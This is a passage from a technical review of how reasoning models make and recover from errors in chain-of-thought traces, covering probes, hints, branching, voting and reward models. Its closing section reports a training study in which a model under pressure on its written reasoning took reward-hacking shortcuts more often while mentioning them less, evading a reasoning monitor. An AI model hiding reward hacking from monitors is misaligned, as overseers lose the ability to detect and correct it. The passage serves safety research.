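There is better evidence that the intermediate results themselves play a causal role. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models small problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Their linear probes predicted each variable's value rather than whether it was correct. For Qwen2.5-7B, a probe identified A in at most 18% of cases before the trace began, but in at least 97% during it. The model therefore probably worked out the answer as it wrote.

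They then used *activation patching*, which copies hidden states from a run on one problem into a run on another. If the second run then gives the first problem's answer, the copied states helped determine it. Patching the later equations of the trace often changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in this way, while patching the problem statement had little effect. A value copied from another problem is usually wrong for the current one, so the experiment imitates error propagation inside the network.

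In these problems, hidden states that carry a wrong value can cause a wrong answer. But the models were close to 100% accurate, and each result in their fixed-format traces led directly to the next. On ordinary word problems, a model can more easily bypass a wrong step, so the answer may depend less on the last value in the trace.

The same probes can also show where a value went wrong. In the cases Kudo and colleagues examined, when Llama-3.2-3B gave an incorrect value for B, a probe had often read the correct value from the model's hidden states a few tokens earlier. In those cases, the model appears to have computed the right number and then written a different one, for reasons that remain unclear.

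## Preventing a wrong answer once an error is suspected

When a system flags a possible error in a trace, it can sample a new continuation, restart the model from a prefix that ends before the error, give the model missing information, or compare the trace's answer with those from other traces. The best choice depends on whether the model can still reach the correct answer, and from which point.

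### Matching the remedy to the failure

If the correct answer is known, rollouts can show which remedy is likely to help:

| Where rollouts still succeed | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| From the current prefix | An unlucky continuation | Resample from here |
| Only from an earlier prefix | A step spoiled the trace | Return to the earlier prefix |
| Nowhere, even from the start | The model lacks a fact or method | Supply information or use a stronger model |

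More than half of the wrong traces that Subhnil and colleagues tested belong in the last row. A deployed system doesn't know the correct answer, so it has to guess which row a trace belongs in from other signs.

In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied eight Qwen3 and Gemma 4 reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They call a point in a trace an *execution bottleneck* if at least one of several continuations from it succeeds, and a *knowledge bottleneck* if none does.

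In one experiment, researchers interrupted wrong reasoning traces at four points, from 20% to 90% of the way through, and added one of three texts: an expression of doubt ("Wait, let me double-check."), a hint from the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro that didn't reveal the answer, or a hint for an unrelated problem. At knowledge bottlenecks, the relevant hint raised the continuation value far more than the expression of doubt did, and the unrelated hint hardly helped.

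The term "knowledge bottleneck" is too strong, however. The study kept only problems that a model solved in 25% to 75% of 16 attempts, so the model could sometimes solve them from scratch. If every continuation from a later point failed, the trace probably contained an error that the model no longer corrected, and starting over might also have worked. A hint can also help by suggesting an approach rather than supplying a missing fact.

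Questions that a model always gets wrong are better evidence of missing knowledge. In *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025), researchers gave four small Qwen and Gemma models six kinds of help on questions they had answered wrongly. The models still failed most of the questions they had always gotten wrong, unless the help directly stated the missing fact.

Even then, a model may not be able to use the information. *Diagnosis is not a policy* (2026) tested the effect of giving six models more context. The table shows how many initially wrong answers the added context corrected when the evidence was sufficient to answer the question and when it was not.

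| Model | Sufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B | 11.9% | 5.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen 27B | 69.5% | 19.5% |
| Gemma 4B | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 12B | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 27B | 33.3% | 10.7% |

On the main test, extra context lowered the overall accuracy of Qwen 14B and Gemma 4B, so it must have spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. It helped both 27-billion-parameter models. Lee, Kang and colleagues also found that larger models generally made better use of hints.

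In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained to ask stronger models for help while reasoning. The helper sees only the question it is asked, not the original problem, and correct answers earn less reward in training the more they cost to obtain. On 1,158 hard problems, the share with at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose from 21.2% to 46.0%. Qwen3-14B reached 41.6% and cost 2.7 times as much to run. About half of the gain may come from access to a stronger model alone, since a single reply from the cheapest helper before reasoning began raised the share to 34.1%. Only 16.9% of the trained model's individual attempts were correct, so someone would still have to pick the right answer out of the eight.

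The trained model tended to ask for help at useful moments. In a test on 50 problems, the helper's reply raised the continuation value by 5.3 points on average, while letting the model think further from the same moments barely raised it.

### Predicting which failures can be fixed

Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, tried to use the token probabilities in failed traces, rather than the text, to choose a remedy. They tested small reasoning models, mostly fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 with up to 4 billion parameters, on programming, grade-school mathematics and science. Of 1,423 problems that a model had failed at least once in ten attempts, retrying was enough for 43%, and nothing they tried worked for 20%. For the other 37%, retrying succeeded at most half the time and another intervention did clearly better.

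Retrying samples from the same probabilities, so the model's preferred token stays the most likely one. The alternative combines these probabilities with those of the original model, before fine-tuning:

p ∝ p_tuned^0.7 · p_original^0.3

Suppose the tuned model gives a wrong token a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, while the original model gives them 20% and 80%. Combining the models gives the right token 53%, so it becomes the more likely of the two.

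Islah and colleagues argue that only this kind of intervention can fix an error the model confidently prefers. But retrying produced correct answers to about 40% of the problems in the main group they classified this way, compared with 65% of those they could not classify. Retrying can plausibly work on such errors because sampling sometimes picks the second-choice token.

Choosing the intervention by type of failure rescued 891 problems, compared with 860 for retrying and 879 for applying the combined probabilities at a random point in every trace. This small gain may be overstated, because the researchers chose the best intervention for each group using the same results. A separate rule, fixed in advance, raised the success rate by 12.2% on the problems where the choice could matter. However, in the breakdown by model and task, this rule could not do worse than the baseline intervention,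 because it could fall back on that intervention, using up to twice the compute.

The best intervention for an individual problem remained unpredictable. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) similarly found, across 2,225 labelled agent failures, that the type of failure gives only partial information about what will help.

### Branching before a risky step

Returning to an earlier prefix helps only if the model can succeed from there. Zhu and colleagues took failed traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and resampled from the last valid segment before an error. In just over 20% of the traces, at least one new continuation reached the correct answer. Removing the wrong text may also help, since Feng and colleagues raised the chance of success by removing failed branches.

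GUARD, the method they developed from these findings, tries alternatives before the model writes a risky step:

1. After each break between steps, such as a blank line, GUARD measures the entropy of the next token. It intervenes if this is above the 90th percentile for the trace so far.
2. The model writes three continuations of 200 tokens. One is its normal continuation, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:".
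3. GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy and discards the others.
4. Once the trace has used 80% of its 10,000-token limit, GUARD stops branching. If the model then tries to write "Wait", GUARD ends the reasoning instead and the model has to answer.

The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, with the average number of tokens in brackets. Chain of Draft prompts the model to keep its reasoning brief. Best-of-N samples several complete traces and selects one. Reflexion retries after an outside signal about whether the answer was correct.

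| Method | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 36.2% (6,600) | 51.3% (6,000) | 61.8% (6,600) |
| Chain of Draft | 38.3% (6,100) | 54.2% (4,900) | 65.7% (5,000) |
| Best-of-N | 42.6% (24,400) | 53.4% (21,800) | 63.1% (21,800) |
| Reflexion | 43.8% (9,800) | 58.2% (8,600) | 68.9% (9,300) |
| GUARD | 45.0% (7,300) | 59.8% (6,700) | 71.3% (7,500) |

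GUARD added about nine points for 11% to 14% more tokens. Zhu and colleagues then removed one part at a time on the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Part removed | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | |
| "Wait" branch | 57.1% | −2.7 |
| "Let me reconsider" branch | 55.4% | −4.4 |
| Normal branch | 54.3% | −5.5 |
| Late stopping rule | 53.0% | −6.8 |

Without the stopping rule, GUARD was only 1.7 points better than ordinary generation. Much of its gain may therefore come from answering before tokens run out rather than from avoiding errors. The token limit was tight, since ordinary traces by the smallest model averaged 8,900 tokens on AIME 2024. Chain of Draft, which used fewer tokens, also improved all three models. Testing the stopping rule alone would help separate the two effects.

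GUARD also raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five mathematics benchmarks from 19.6% to 26.7%. This model isn't trained to write long traces, so the token limit is less likely to explain the gain.

### Confident errors

Choosing the lowest-entropy branch can also preserve a confident error, because entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, not whether the tokens are correct. In the base-16 problem, "five digits at four bits each gives 20" may be easier to predict than a continuation that checks the leading digit. GUARD would then keep the wrong calculation. If the model misreads a problem with low entropy, GUARD may not intervene at all. The ablations removed whole branches but did not compare the lowest-entropy branch with a random one, so they can't show how often the selection rule picks a good branch.

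Evidence from complete traces suggests that the risk varies by model. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, compared correct and wrong traces for the same problem on four mathematics and science benchmarks. On one measure, confidence near the end of the trace, GPT-OSS-120B was more confident in the correct trace 57% to 73% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Ministral3-14B was more confident in the correct trace only 35% to 42% of the time, so picking the more confident trace would have been worse than picking at random. Short branches may behave differently from whole traces, but anyone building a system that selects by confidence should first check whether the model is more confident when it is correct.

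### Selecting among first steps

Liao and colleagues used a process reward model to select reasoning traces before they were complete. For each question, the reasoning model generated the first 512 tokens of 64 traces. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored these openings, and the reasoning model completed only the 16 with the highest scores. A vote among those 16 traces decided the answer. The table compares the results with those of a vote among 64 complete traces, averaged over three competition mathematics benchmarks and GPQA.

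| Model | 64 complete traces | Best 16 openings | Share of tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.2% | 41.5% | 28% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.2% | 70.1% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.8% | 68.9% | 28% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 57.6% | 57.9% | 29% |

The comparison shows that 64 complete traces were unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the scoring helped. A vote among about 18 random traces would take the same compute as this method and might be nearly as accurate. A reward model ten times larger gave similar results, as did one trained to judge final answers. That could mean any reasonable scorer works, or that the scores have little effect.

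The scorer also uses only the first 512 tokens of each trace. On AIME 2024, the smallest model's traces averaged about 12,000 tokens, so this opening was about 4% of an average trace. Shortening it to 256 tokens lowered accuracy.

### Weighting answers by how often they recur

Prefix consistency, the method that Iwase and colleagues propose, needs neither a reward model nor token probabilities. It cuts each finished trace after 75% of its tokens, has the model write the rest again, and checks whether the answer stays the same. Correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones for all five models on all four benchmarks, though the gap varied:

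| Model and benchmark | Correct answers that recurred | Wrong answers that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| Ministral3-14B, AIME 2025 | 77.3% | 26.1% |
| Nemotron2-9B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45.0% | 37.5% |

In the version that gave the largest savings, an answer that recurs gets a full vote. If the answer changes, the old and new answers each get an eighth of a vote.

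Suppose that six of ten traces for the library problem give the wrong answer, 36, and four give the correct answer, 46. An ordinary vote would choose 36. The model then rewrites the last quarter of each trace. Of the four traces that gave 46, three give it again and one changes to 36. Of the six that gave 36, two give it again, two change to 46 and two change to 55. The answer 46 gets 3 + 3/8 votes and 36 gets 2 + 5/8, so the correct answer wins.

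With only two possible answers and many traces, prefix consistency finds the correct one if its share of the original answers is greater than

r_W / (r_C + r_W)

where r_C and r_W are the chances that a correct and a wrong answer recur. An ordinary vote needs a share above 50%. At GPT-OSS-120B's average rates on FrontierScience-Olympiad, the threshold would be about 25%.

With a budget of one million tokens per problem, prefix consistency matched or beat the other voting methods on the two harder benchmarks. Its advantage was smaller on AIME 2025, where ordinary voting already did well. Iwase and colleagues also found that prefix consistency needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary voting, and up to 21 times fewer, to get 99% of the gain that ordinary voting can provide over a single trace.

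The token savings from prefix consistency are usually smaller than in the best case. For GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, ordinary voting used 45,000 tokens per problem to reach 75% of its gain, 107,000 to reach 90%, and 2.5 million to reach 99%. Prefix consistency used about a third fewer tokens at the 75% target and about half as many at the 90% target. It was less efficient than ordinary voting for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where single traces were already right 90% of the time.

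Prefix consistency can't detect an error that the model keeps repeating. Any error in the first 75% of the trace stays in the text, and in many of the traces Subhnil and colleagues studied, the model could no longer recover by that point. Cutting the trace earlier would give the model more chance to avoid the error, but would use more tokens.

### False alarms and missed errors

An intervention can turn a right answer wrong as well as the reverse. Suppose that a share q of the flagged traces are heading for a wrong answer, and that the intervention repairs a wrong trace with probability r and spoils a right one with probability d. The change in accuracy among flagged traces is

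q · r − (1 − q) · d

Suppose an intervention corrects 30% of the traces that are going wrong (r = 0.3) and spoils 10% of those that are going right (d = 0.1). It then improves accuracy only when more than a quarter of flagged traces are going wrong. If only a tenth are (q = 0.1), accuracy on flagged traces falls by six points. This threshold can be hard to meet, because many alarms are false and many real errors do not change the final answer.

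When an error is suspected, voting is safer than replacing the answer because the original answer still counts as a vote. Changing the network's internal state is also riskier than voting, and it has not reliably corrected errors.

Rules that suppress backtracking can raise false alarms by flagging useful backtracking as an error. GUARD's late stopping rule treats every "Wait" as unproductive, but ARBOR's evidence suggests that about half of such changes of direction abandon a branch that can no longer succeed. Lee, Kang and colleagues compared continuations after words such as "wait" and "alternatively" with continuations from the same point in which the model could not use them. Across 13,400 cases, the words helped most when the model was uncertain and could still reach the correct answer, and they helped larger models more.

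Banning such words throughout a trace would therefore harm stronger models most. GUARD's rule is easier to justify because it applies only near the token limit, when the alternative may be no answer. With a higher limit, the rule might cut off useful corrections.

### Penalising errors in the written reasoning

All of these remedies leave the model unchanged, except for training it to ask for help. A developer could instead penalise bad steps during training, but the model might then learn to hide them.

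Google reported evidence of this in October 2026, when Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented the company's safety work on a new model. To estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on the written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. The analysis looked at reward hacking, which means using a shortcut to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026):

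- Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, so the pressure probably caused the decline. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that searched the reasoning for these mentions would have shown an improvement while the problem got worse.

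Training on the written reasoning doesn't always have this effect. In the March 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, adding a monitor's judgement of the reasoning to the reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents when optimisation was light.

Penalizing a model for mentioning a successful shortcut can teach it to take the shortcut silently, because the shortcut still earns a reward. A wrong step that leads to a wrong answer earns nothing, so training gives the model less incentive to keep making the mistake and hide it. But a penalty on every visible error would also fall on wrong steps that the model later corrects. The model could avoid the penalty by writing down fewer intermediate results and doubts, which would make errors harder to find and might weaken self-correction. Using a monitor only to reject or resample traces avoids this pressure, as long as its judgements don't feed back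 into training.
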